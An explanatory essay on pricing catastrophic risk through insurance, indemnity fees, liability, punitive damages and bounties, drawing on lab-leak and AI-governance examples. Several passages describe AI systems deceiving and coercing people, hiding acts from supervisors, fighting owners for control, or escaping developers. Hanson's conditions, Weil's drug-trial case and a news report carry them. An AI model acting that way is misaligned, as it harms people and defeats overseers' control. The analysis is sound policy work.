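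A charge in advance might have changed this. Suppose an assessor had put the yearly chance of an outbreak like that of 2007 at 1 in 50, and the chance of one like Britain's 2001 epidemic, which cost about £8 billion, at 1 in 1,000. The charge would have been about £11 million a year, almost as much as the institute's annual budget for Pirbright. New drains would then have been an obvious way to save money. When a faulty valve at Merial released live virus again in November 2007, the improved drains contained it.

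Compulsory insurance would have covered only part of the damage, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. Farmers whose animals were slaughtered reached a settlement. Others had healthy animals but lost money because the government had banned the movement of livestock, and in 2009 the High Court ruled that they could recover nothing. Old Square Chambers' *D Pride & Partners v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009), written by the institute's own lawyers, explains that this held even under *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an old English rule about dangerous things that escape from someone's land. The summary by InforMEA, a United Nations legal database, gives a similar account of the judge's reasoning, including the fear of unlimited claims. Strict liability alone would therefore not have been enough, and a new law would have had to specify which indirect losses counted. This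 also matters for a pandemic, because much of the economic damage could come from measures to contain it.

A centrally set charge can include indirect losses without anyone having to prove a claim in court. It can also cover the risk that terrorists use published results, even though it may be impossible to trace the harm to a particular laboratory. This is a substantial advantage, because Gryphon Scientific found that risks from malicious acts looked at least as large as those from accidents.

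| | Compulsory insurance | Centrally set charge |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the price | Insurers, who lose money if it is too low | Officials, who have no money at stake |
| Losses at Pirbright | Covers the slaughtered animals, but not losses from the movement ban unless the law changes | Can cover both |
| Deliberate misuse of results | Hard to cover, because someone must prove who is liable | Can be part of the charge |
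| Worst disasters | Covered only up to a limit | Can be part of the charge |
| Main weakness | Insurers may refuse to offer it | Political pressure may distort it |

Pirbright also shows why political pressure is a serious problem. Defra licensed the site and provided 43% of the institute's income there, so a high charge might have made the research it was buying more expensive. The site's regulator knew that live virus was probably reaching the drains but trusted a chemical treatment further along, and senior managers did not know about the weaknesses. An assessor who relied on Defra would probably have set the charge too low. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), an earlier version of the plan, leaves open who should assess the risk and whether the money should stay in one country when the danger is global.

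Insurers have a stronger reason to get the price right, but only for losses they might have to pay. Farquhar and colleagues accept that no insurer could cover a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions, so they suggest a limit on liability. At $1 million per life, a pandemic that killed 100 million people would be a $100 trillion loss. If liability were limited to $10 billion, the premium would reflect only a ten-thousandth of that loss. Insurance could therefore put a reasonable price on an accident like the one at Pirbright, but a public body would have to set the charge for extinction risk.

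The same limitation affects a common answer to the worry about invented harms. In a discussion of *Requiring liability insurance for dual-use research with potentially catastrophic consequences*, a set of Global Priorities Project notes that preceded the plan, a critic feared that politicians would invent externalities to blame on researchers. The reply was that if the work is really safe, some insurer will cover it cheaply, whatever politicians say. This holds for accidents that insurers would survive. But cover against extinction would be cheap even for very dangerous work, because no insurer would be left to pay a claim, so a low price would not show that the work was safe.

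Either route could discourage laboratories from reporting accidents if a report raised their costs. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that assessors ignore recent accidents, or that the law forbid insurers from raising premiums because of them. This would protect honest laboratories, but it would also exclude some of the best evidence about which ones are careless. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) expects the same reluctance among AI developers and argues that governments will have to require some disclosure.

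Researchers could also avoid the charge by moving their work abroad. Farquhar and colleagues think that many scientists would rather stay at leading laboratories, and they suggest that top journals require proof of insurance before publishing certain kinds of paper. This requirement would probably influence academics, whose careers depend on publication, but it would not affect a company or military programme that kept its results secret.

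### A government indemnity for AI developers

Commercial insurers are even further from covering a catastrophe caused by AI. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, they limit AI policies to tens of millions of dollars. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, therefore proposes that the government act as the insurer. Any developer that trained a model above a certain size would have to join an indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run, and the government would promise to cover the largest losses. He prefers this to having courts award extra damages after smaller accidents, partly because developers would know the price before they started training.

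The fee would depend on effective compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations in the run multiplied by the efficiency of its methods relative to a standard. A run of $10^{25}$ operations with methods three times as efficient as the standard would count as $3 \times 10^{25}$. A government agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and experts would estimate the probabilities in a survey. If the experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, that danger would add $100 million to the fee.

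Trout criticises the indemnity fees that American nuclear operators paid, because the fees depended on a plant's maximum power and did not reward safer operation. A fee based on compute alone would have the same fault, since a developer could lower it only by training a smaller model. To reward better safeguards, the survey would have to cover each developer's precautions as well as the size of its models. Trout mentions individual fees but doesn't explain in detail how they would work.

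#### Paying experts for honest answers

The survey has to reward honesty without waiting to see who was right, because nobody could pay the winners after an extinction. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. If a share $x$ of the experts give an answer and the average prediction was $y$, each of them scores

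$$\log_2\frac{x}{y}.$$

Suppose 100 experts say whether the risk from a training run is above or below 1 in 1,000. On average they predict that 20% will say "above", but 40% do. Those who said "above" score $\log_2(40/20) = 1$, and those who said "below" score $\log_2(60/80)$, or about −0.4. The organisers convert the scores into money and add a reward for predicting the group's answers accurately.

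This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An expert who has concluded that the risk is high will suspect that others have seen the same warning signs and that the group underestimates how many have. She therefore expects to score best by giving her real opinion, as long as she thinks most of the others will be honest too. The method also rewards sincerity rather than accuracy, so a group that shares a mistake can still score well.

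The survey would include developers because they know things about their models that outsiders don't. They could report what their secrets imply about the risk without revealing the secrets. They would also have an obvious reason to lie, since even a 1% cut in a $100 million fee is worth $1 million. Trout suggests either making the rewards much larger or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Under the second option, a developer's answers would affect only its rivals' fees, and it might exaggerate their risks. He would therefore include far more independent experts than developers, fine anyone who colluded, and ban private polls just before the survey, because people could learn from them what to predict.

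#### Matching money for safety research

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research that helps developers reduce the risk. Such research is a public good for the industry, because a discovery by one company can lower the fees of all of them, so each would like the others to pay for it. His remedy is quadratic financing, in which the government tops up private contributions by a formula that favours projects with many supporters. If the contributions are $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n$, the project receives

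$$\left(\sqrt{c_1} + \sqrt{c_2} + \dots + \sqrt{c_n}\right)^2.$$

If four developers each give $1 million to a project, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. If only one developer contributes, giving $4 million, the government adds nothing. The broad support in the first case suggests that the research would help the whole industry.

A single company could cheat the formula by splitting its $4 million among four fake contributors to collect the $12 million, so the government would need to check who the contributors really were. Since only developers would choose the projects, the money would go towards dangers that affected their fees, and developers would have little reason to fund research on any danger the survey left out.

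#### What the government could charge for

Trout concedes in a footnote that governments, like companies, could not pay damages for extinction. The promise to cover losses would matter after a disaster that left most people alive, but for extinction the fee amounts to a Pigouvian charge, a tax equal to the harm that an activity is expected to do to others. It would differ from Soares's premium mainly because the government would keep the money or spend it on research instead of paying it to everyone at risk. The charge would be far too low if the government counted only its own citizens' lives.

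A tax has some practical advantages. Faivre and Cen point out that governments already know how to collect taxes, and that the US Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority, while other laws would need more support. They also warn that AI companies may move their computing to countries with lower taxes. A government could respond by taxing every company that sells AI services in its territory, wherever the company trains its models. But it could not collect from a foreign company that trained a dangerous model only for its own use.

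Trout still wants to design a federal scheme for AI disasters that cost more than about $10 billion. On *Cristian Trout*, his page for a research training programme, he warns that a badly designed scheme would subsidise AI companies. If the government charged $10 million to cover a training run with an expected loss of $100 million, it would be giving the developer $90 million. He considers forecasting the losses the critical challenge.

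Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose starting with an AI version of a US Treasury exercise on terrorism. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires all but the smallest insurers in its terrorism programme to estimate what it would cost them. The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. An AI version would help officials estimate the damage from disasters that nobody has seen. However, the insurers assume that the attack happens, so their answers don't show how likely it is. For extinction, that probability is the harder part of the premium to estimate.

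## The case for liability and bounties

Anyone who charges for a risk in advance, as Trout's indemnity scheme would, has to estimate it before anything goes wrong. A court can wait until someone has suffered harm, when there is more evidence, but no court would exist after an extinction. The economist Robin Hanson and the law professor Gabriel Weil therefore both propose punishing smaller harms that have the same causes. A carmaker that has to pay heavily whenever its faulty brakes break someone's leg will fix the brakes, which also prevents deaths.

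### Hanson's formula

Hanson described his version in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly and then kills everyone. Hanson worries about this less than some people do, so he looked for a policy that would impose little burden if the danger is small and help a lot if it is large.

The scenario requires the AI to find an unusually powerful way to improve itself, its values to change greatly, and its owners to overlook this or do nothing until the AI can hide its plans or defeat them. Hanson therefore expects many more cases in which only some of this happens. For example, an AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners but lack the skills to do much damage.

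When an AI system harms someone, its owner would owe damages of

$$D = (M + H) \times F^N.$$

Here $D$ is the damages, $H$ is the harm to the victims, and $N$ is how many of eight conditions contributed to it. Lawmakers would choose the other two numbers in advance: $M$, a sum of money above zero, and $F$, a multiplier above 1. The eight conditions are:

- the AI was improving itself;
- it was acting as an agent, pursuing goals on its own;
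- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owner for control of itself;
- it stole property from people other than its owner.

Suppose $M$ is $1 million, $F$ is 3 and the victims suffer $9 million of harm. If two conditions contributed, the owner owes $10 million × 9, or $90 million. If six did, the owner owes $7.29 billion. Better monitoring that removed one of the six would cut this to $2.43 billion, so the owner gains from the precaution even if the accident still happens.

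The fixed sum $M$ matters when a very close call hurts almost nobody. If an AI that met all eight conditions stole only $10,000 before engineers stopped it, its owner would owe about $6.6 billion, compared with about $66 million without $M$.

Hanson hopes that people who accept the general idea would then only have to argue about $M$ and $F$. But the choice of $F$ makes an enormous difference, as these damages for the same $9 million of harm show:

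| Conditions that contributed | $F = 2$ | $F = 3$ | $F = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $40 million | $90 million | $250 million |
| 4 | $160 million | $810 million | $6.25 billion |
| 6 | $640 million | $7.29 billion | $156 billion |
| 8 | $2.56 billion | $65.6 billion | $3.9 trillion |

Hanson would make owners strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. Courts already do this for unusual activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where it is hard to judge how much care is enough. He would also require insurance, since many owners would otherwise be unable to pay damages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt, said he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it everywhere.

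In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil told the interviewer, Filan, that Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil finds the formula fairly arbitrary because it gives all eight conditions equal weight and treats each as simply present or absent. An AI can be partly self-improving, for example. If five other conditions clearly applied and $F$ were 3, a dispute over whether the AI counted as self-improving would be worth $4.86 billion. A more basic weakness is that the formula does not account for how likely a catastrophe was.

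### Weil's changes to tort law

Weil would tie damages to the size of the danger. He wants three changes to American tort law, which people use to sue over most harms other than a broken contract.

Weil would start by making developers of advanced AI strictly liable. Under the usual negligence rule, a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and in *Your AI Breaks It?* Weil argues that courts interpret reasonable care narrowly. If an SUV driver ran someone over, a court would ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether they needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. A court might likewise ask whether an AI company ran the standard tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. As long as nobody knows how to make such systems reliably safe, victims will struggle to name a precaution that the company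 should have taken.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes adding punitive damages to cover the catastrophe that might have happened. He imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million altogether. A jury decides that releasing the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

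The third change is compulsory insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a system only if it found an insurer willing to cover it at an affordable price, or investors willing to put up the money instead. This would restrain developers who think the danger is imaginary, because they would have to persuade a more cautious insurer or investor. It would also make them pay something before any accident. As Weil understands it, current policies cover only up to about $10 billion, so for anything close to extinction he relies on punitive damages.

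### Precautions that prevent both harms

Punitive damages for small harms help only if the precautions that prevent those harms also make a catastrophe less likely. This probably holds for a laboratory's drains, because a sound pipe contains both mild and deadly viruses. It is less clear for AI. Training a system not to deceive patients might make it more honest in general, or might only stop it from deceiving patients.

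Weil builds this test into a formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. Let $U$ be the total expected loss from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. One victim's share of the punitive damages is then

$$S = U \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}.$$

$C_P$ is the victim's ordinary compensation, and $C_T$ is the total that the developer should expect to owe all victims. The elasticity $E_P$ is the percentage by which precautions against this victim's injury would reduce the risk of catastrophe, divided by the percentage by which they would reduce the injury itself. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, $E_P$ is 1. If they halve the injury but reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, $E_P$ is 0.2. $E_A$ is the average elasticity across all the injuries.

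Suppose the AI in the drug trial caused $5 million of harm by deceiving patients and another $5 million by losing medical records. If the elasticity is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the lost records, the average is 0.6. The deceived patients would share about $1.67 billion of the $2 billion, and those harmed by the lost records would share about $330 million. The developer would therefore have five times as much reason to prevent the deception as to prevent the loss of records.

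The formula uses only the ratio of the two elasticities, so the total would be $2 billion even if every injury were only very weakly connected to the danger. A court would have to apply Weil's test before using the formula, and refuse punitive damages where the connection is too weak.

### Strict liability or negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil about strict liability. He argues that releasing a dangerous system can itself be negligent, just as it can be negligent to sell a drug too harmful for anyone to use. In the lawsuits he has examined, AI developers have all said that they took reasonable precautions. None has argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

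He also argues that negligence works better when a disaster would bankrupt the company. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses between three safety programmes to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $200 billion:

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss to society | Expected loss to the developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
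| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is clearly best for society. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme, which would cost it $60 million including the expected loss, compared with $75 million for the advanced one. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable, the developer would choose it because it would cost only $50 million.

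On these figures, negligence would not encourage the comprehensive programme as well, though Ramakrishnan thinks it would. If courts demanded that programme, the developer would spend $200 million to avoid a total cost of $60 million, so it would do better to keep the basic programme and risk a lawsuit. Negligence therefore improves on strict liability here only if courts don't demand too much.

Weil's punitive damages and insurance requirement are meant to address this problem by making developers pay before a catastrophe bankrupts them. He adds that a developer can satisfy a negligence rule by following established practice, whereas strict liability also rewards it for discovering new precautions. That seems important in a field where established practices may not be good enough.

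### When near misses are rare

All of this depends on smaller accidents coming first. If Hanson's eight conditions were independent and each had a one-in-two chance of being present, cases with exactly six would be 28 times as common as cases with all eight. But the conditions are probably not independent. An AI that is good enough at deception to fight its owners may also be good enough to win, and one that waits for its chance may harm nobody until then.

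Some evidence suggests that warnings do occur. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* mentioned recent security incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. Weil also expects some misaligned systems to reveal themselves because they have narrow goals or don't plan far ahead. He points out that companies only have to think such cases are likely. A clear law could therefore work even if no company ever had to pay under it.

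Rarer near misses require larger awards. In the drug trial, $2 billion is the right amount only if a system with this flaw is certain to cause a smaller accident first. If the chance of that is only one in ten, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for $2 billion of risk, so the court would have to award $20 billion. Weil's formula produces this increase if $C_T$ is the harm the developer should have expected before release, but not if courts use the harm that actually occurred, as he suggests they could.

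The size of the awards is also limited. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with ten near misses the limit falls to ten times that loss. At $1 million per life, extinction would cost about 27,000 times the value of the $300 billion firm in the earlier example. Near misses would therefore have to be at least 27,000 times as likely as extinction for such a firm to pay the full cost of the risk.

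For liability to match the expected loss from a project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, a near miss must have at least a 2.7% chance, which is plausible. For a project with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the expected loss is $8 trillion, and taking everything the firm owns would not be enough even if a near miss were certain. Liability could therefore charge firms properly for small extinction risks that come with frequent near misses. For larger risks, the threat of bankruptcy could still frighten a firm, but it would be much too weak.

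Companies might also learn to prevent the small harms that serve as warnings without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Under Weil's formula, a developer that only reduces the small harms pays less ordinary compensation but still owes the same punitive damages. A developer that eliminates them completely avoids punitive damages too, because nobody can sue. Weil acknowledges that this could happen, and his formula does not solve the problem.

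Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages companies from looking for dangers, because a company that finds and records a risk creates evidence for future plaintiffs. Weil's rule would reduce this problem by holding a developer responsible for what it should have known as well as what it did know. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for companies that fail to investigate or disclose harms, or that don't hire independent investigators. He still thinks regulators will have to check on developers before anything goes wrong. A large lawsuit could even make a company more reckless, because a company that already expects to go bankrupt has little to lose by racing ahead to try to earn enough to survive.

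### What courts could estimate and award

A jury would have to decide whether the chance of a catastrophe that never happened was one in a million or one in a billion. At $1 million per life, the expected harm would be $8 billion in the first case and $8 million in the second. Weil suggests that specialists could test whether a system was capable of causing particular kinds of catastrophe, and how likely it was to do so. The jury would then estimate what a reasonable developer should have believed when it released the system.

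His main reply is that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. Regulators have to make theirs before seeing how a system fails, while a jury makes its estimate afterward. He adds that individual juries don't have to be accurate as long as juries don't consistently err in one direction.

That last point is too optimistic when awards can exceed what a company owns. Suppose the correct award is $8 billion, but one jury in 100 awards $800 billion and the others award nothing. The average is correct, but a firm worth $300 billion would expect to pay only $3 billion, because it couldn't pay the $800 billion in full.

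American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil says the constitutional right to due process also limits how far they can exceed ordinary compensation. They are 200 times ordinary compensation in his drug trial and about 800 times in Hanson's example with six conditions. Shavell, who described the judgment-proof problem, argued long ago with the economist Mitchell Polinsky that punitive damages should make up for harms that escape punishment. Courts have not adopted their approach, and Weil doesn't expect them to adopt his.

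Weil puts more hope in legislatures. A state could abolish the requirement of malice or recklessness by statute, and because the statute would warn companies in advance, it might satisfy the Supreme Court's concern about fair notice. He thinks even one state changing its rules would achieve a lot. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he accepts that work may move to countries with weaker rules. Developers there would still be liable for harm they caused in stricter countries, but victims might struggle to collect from a developer with few assets where the harm occurred. He also expects liability to have little effect on government projects, because officials care more about political consequences than financial ones.

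### Bounties for exposing dangerous work

Hanson has also proposed fine-insured bounties, which, unlike his and Weil's liability proposals, don't require a victim before a court can act. Anyone who proved that somebody broke the law would collect a reward from the fine, and everyone would have to carry insurance that guaranteed payment of their fines. Private bounty hunters would then do much of the work of the police, and insurers would have a reason to keep their customers from breaking the law.

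The website Extinction Bounties promotes a narrower version of this system that would apply only to activities that could end humanity, such as training a new frontier AI model or trying to make a far more dangerous virus in a gain-of-function laboratory. It argues that Hanson's original scheme is too harsh for everyday offences, where police discretion and the occasional warning protect people's privacy and keep punishments proportionate.

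Anyone in the world, including employees and suppliers, could report a project. If their evidence led to a conviction, they would receive a reward from the offender's fine, and the insurer would guarantee payment. The website compares this to the American financial regulator's whistleblower programme. Insurers would raise premiums for customers who behaved suspiciously, or refuse to cover them.

The scheme should work best against large projects. If each of 200 employees had an independent 1% chance of reporting the work, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 87%. With five employees, it would be about 5%. Small groups could therefore make a dangerous virus with little risk of exposure, and a fine would not deter someone who wanted to kill everyone.

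Innocent people would have two protections. Accusers would get nothing without a conviction in court, and insurance would protect ordinary people, such as software engineers, against false accusations. The insurer would have good reason to fund a strong defence, since it would have to pay the fine if the defence failed. But insurance spreads the cost of false accusations without discouraging them. If the reward were $1 billion and a weak case had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a wrongful conviction, the case would be worth $1 million on average to the accuser. Requiring a large deposit that accusers would lose if their case failed would help, though it might also deter honest employees who couldn't afford it.

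The bounty rewards people for exposing an activity, so the scheme doesn't depend on near misses, but lawmakers would have to decide in advance which activities were too dangerous. A flat fine for training a frontier model would punish careful and reckless developers equally, so in practice it would be a ban that private citizens helped to enforce.

Extinction Bounties expects that every country could agree to the scheme, because nobody wants extinction. But governments disagree about which projects risk it, and the scheme relies on local courts. A government that thought its own project was safe could leave it off the list, and outsiders would have nowhere to collect a bounty.

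### AI liability law in late 2026

In the United States, victims of AI accidents still rely mainly on ordinary state tort law. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, has sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot encouraged him and that the company rushed the product to market despite objections from some of its safety researchers. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable steps.

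The U.S. Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, The Straits Times reported, but its members have proposed several ways to extend liability. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI. States could keep stronger protections of their own, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That would help people who never chose to use the product, whom markets protect least.

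A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make AI developers civilly and criminally liable for failing to take reasonable precautions if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. This standard is closer to negligence than to the strict liability that Hanson and Weil want.

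In March, the White House proposed to shield developers from lawsuits and override state laws on their liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but also override state AI laws. Overriding state liability law could close off Weil's most promising route, which is for one state to act first.

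The November elections made broader liability more likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) says they are preparing legislation on company liability. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, an AI safety bill, to expand safety incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) says that stronger state laws would survive under her new version. Better reporting would make liability more effective, since victims can't sue over a near miss that a company keeps secret.

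European Union member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive, which is stricter on defective products, into national law. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so people can claim compensation for injury or property damage without proving that the maker was careless. Courts may presume a defect if one is likely but too technically complex to prove. Makers can usually still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may help AI developers. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The product directive compensates victims only for harm suffered, so a European developer would pay nothing extra for a near miss.

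## The case for open and democratic societies

How well a liability law works depends on the legislature that writes it, and a charge for risk or a worldwide halt would require even more of governments. Some critics of government control expect free research, defensive inventions or economic growth to provide more protection than such control would. Others would keep strict controls available but let far more people decide when to use them.

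### The liberal answer to Bostrom

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis implies that some future invention will probably devastate civilisation unless the world has much stronger policing and global governance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a liberal reply, argues that even if he is right about the danger, a global authority would be a poor defence.

One argument for open societies is that some inventions protect against others. Strict control of laboratories might stop an engineered virus, but so might cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or a genetically strengthened immune system. If every dangerous invention has such an antidote, the outcome depends on which comes first. The two are more likely to arrive together when many people are inventing at once, and if the danger comes first, faster progress shortens the wait for the antidote.

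Shortening the wait for an antidote probably helps more than lowering the chance that the deadly invention comes first. Suppose 100 inventions are still to come in random order, including a deadly one and its antidote. If people make them one at a time, the deadly one comes first half the time. If they make ten at a time, it still arrives in an earlier batch than the antidote about 45% of the time. But if each year without the antidote carries a 1% risk of extinction, cutting the wait from 20 years to ten lowers the total risk from 18% to just under 10%.

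One commenter objected that an antidote has to be deployed as well as discovered. An attacker has to release a virus only once, while defenders have to get a vaccine to billions of people. The essay's author answered that an invention should count as an antidote only if it is cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger as soon as both exist. This stricter definition makes it much less certain that every dangerous invention has an antidote.

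Civilisation's survival so far is not very reassuring. The essay estimates that people have made between 220 million and 1 billion inventions and discoveries without destroying civilisation. If every 100,000 inventions carried a 0.007% risk of catastrophe, civilisation would still have had about a 50% chance of surviving 1 billion of them. The essay suggests that people could be making 3 billion inventions a year in 200 years. At the same risk, the chance of surviving a single year would then be only 12%.

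The essay is more persuasive about governments, which may not want to solve a problem even when they can. Many already subsidise fossil fuels and polluting farming because a few well-organised groups benefit. A world government would be open to the same pressures, and to stay in power it would want the most dangerous weapons for itself. It therefore might not prohibit dangerous state projects, a problem Bostrom calls trivial under effective global governance because such a government could simply ban them. It might also suppress useful inventions, including antidotes, if they threatened its position.

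Bans can also stop the wrong people. Lasers could make it cheaper to enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. An international ban on laser enrichment would stop energy companies, which obey the law, but might not stop a government that wanted a bomb.

These are good reasons not to assume that a global authority would make the world safer. They are weaker reasons to leave dangerous research alone, since companies have bad incentives too. The essay accepts that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and that moderate international policing could reduce some other risks. It disagrees with Bostrom mainly about an invention that would let one person kill billions before any defence was ready. Its argument depends on a defence arriving in time, while Bostrom wants a way to stop the attacker if it doesn't.

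### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to deliberately develop defences against dangerous technologies. He calls his programme d/acc, which according to Big Think stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means advancing some technologies ahead of others, and "decentralized" means that nobody's safety should depend on a single authority. He coined the name in an essay responding to the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which called for faster progress in general.

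His examples in biology include air filtration, early detection of new viruses and faster vaccines. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, any combination of measures that prevents more than two-thirds of infections will make the outbreak shrink, regardless of who released the virus or why. Clean air would protect against all 8,000 potential attackers in the earlier surveillance example, including the eight the system missed, without identifying any of them. Bostrom's "freedom tags" would cost about $140 per person a year, which could instead buy a lot of ventilation and protective equipment.

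Defence can also favour the weaker side in a war. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin pointed out that Ukraine had cheaply destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet without a navy of its own. He is still wary of military work because someone who builds a weapon for one war can't control who uses it later.

Big Think argues that the programme suits a time when people distrust institutions. It cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 17% of Americans said they trusted the federal government to do what is right at least most of the time, compared with 73% in 1958. People can install air filters without trusting officials, although they still have to trust whoever makes the filters.

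The main objection is that attack may be easier than defence. A virus that spread from each person to ten others would keep spreading unless precautions prevented more than 90% of infections, and an attacker could look for one that got past the filters. Buterin replied in the interview that an advantage for attackers in one field is not a failure in itself. That is reasonable for most weapons, since a country may be able to make up for weak defences in one field with strengths in others, but it is less reassuring if a weapon from that one field could kill everyone.

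Defence also needs money, and companies can't charge most of the people it protects. Buterin doesn't expect the profit motive alone to produce the right technologies, so he also looks for new ways to fund public goods.

In January 2025, Buterin also proposed ways to slow dangerous technology. Bitcoinist quotes him as writing that if superintelligent AI could arrive within five years, it is "not clear that the default outcome is automatically positive". Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, still puts defensive technology first, but he would also make AI users, deployers and developers legally liable for harm.

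If liability proved too weak, Vitalik Buterin would turn to a "soft pause" that would cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99%, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025). Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies renewed their permission every week. The permission would cover all the chips or none, so no government could use it to shut down only its rivals.

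This revision gives up some decentralisation, because the international bodies would control a switch that affected everyone. But they could use it only to stop large-scale computing, whereas the operators of a surveillance system could target anyone. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), Buterin discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

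### How growth could lower the risk

Buterin wants to speed up particular technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up technology in general would usually make humanity more likely to survive. In their main model, the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe is

$$\delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}.$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume, and $x$ is the share of that maximum they consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous product or paying for pandemic detection. The constant $\bar\delta$ sets the scale of the risk, $\alpha$ measures how fast technology adds to it, and $\beta$ measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it.

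Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 2. Doubling the level of technology doubles the risk, while halving the share consumed cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology but kept its consumption the same would therefore halve its risk.

Richer people have more reason to make that choice. The model measures the wellbeing that people get from consuming an amount $C$ as

$$u(C) = \frac{C^{1-\gamma} - 1}{1-\gamma}.$$

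A person who consumes 1 has a life barely worth living, and a higher $\gamma$ means that extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer. With $\gamma$ at 1.5, someone who consumes 4 would lose about 5% of their wellbeing by giving up a tenth of their consumption, while someone who consumes 64 would lose less than 1% and has a better life to protect.

This produces what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern in which pollution rises as countries industrialise and falls once they can afford to clean up. In their simulation, the yearly risk is about 0.1% today, peaks at just under 0.2% in about 25 years, and then declines as people spend more on safety. In the long run, the yearly risk takes about 170 years to halve. The chance of surviving the entire period is about 65%.

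Faster growth lowers the total risk because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology. If a dangerous period carries a 1% risk per year and lasts 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is 39%. If people get through it in 25 years, the chance is 22%. In the simulation, a leap of ten years' progress today would initially raise the yearly risk by about a fifth but increase the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

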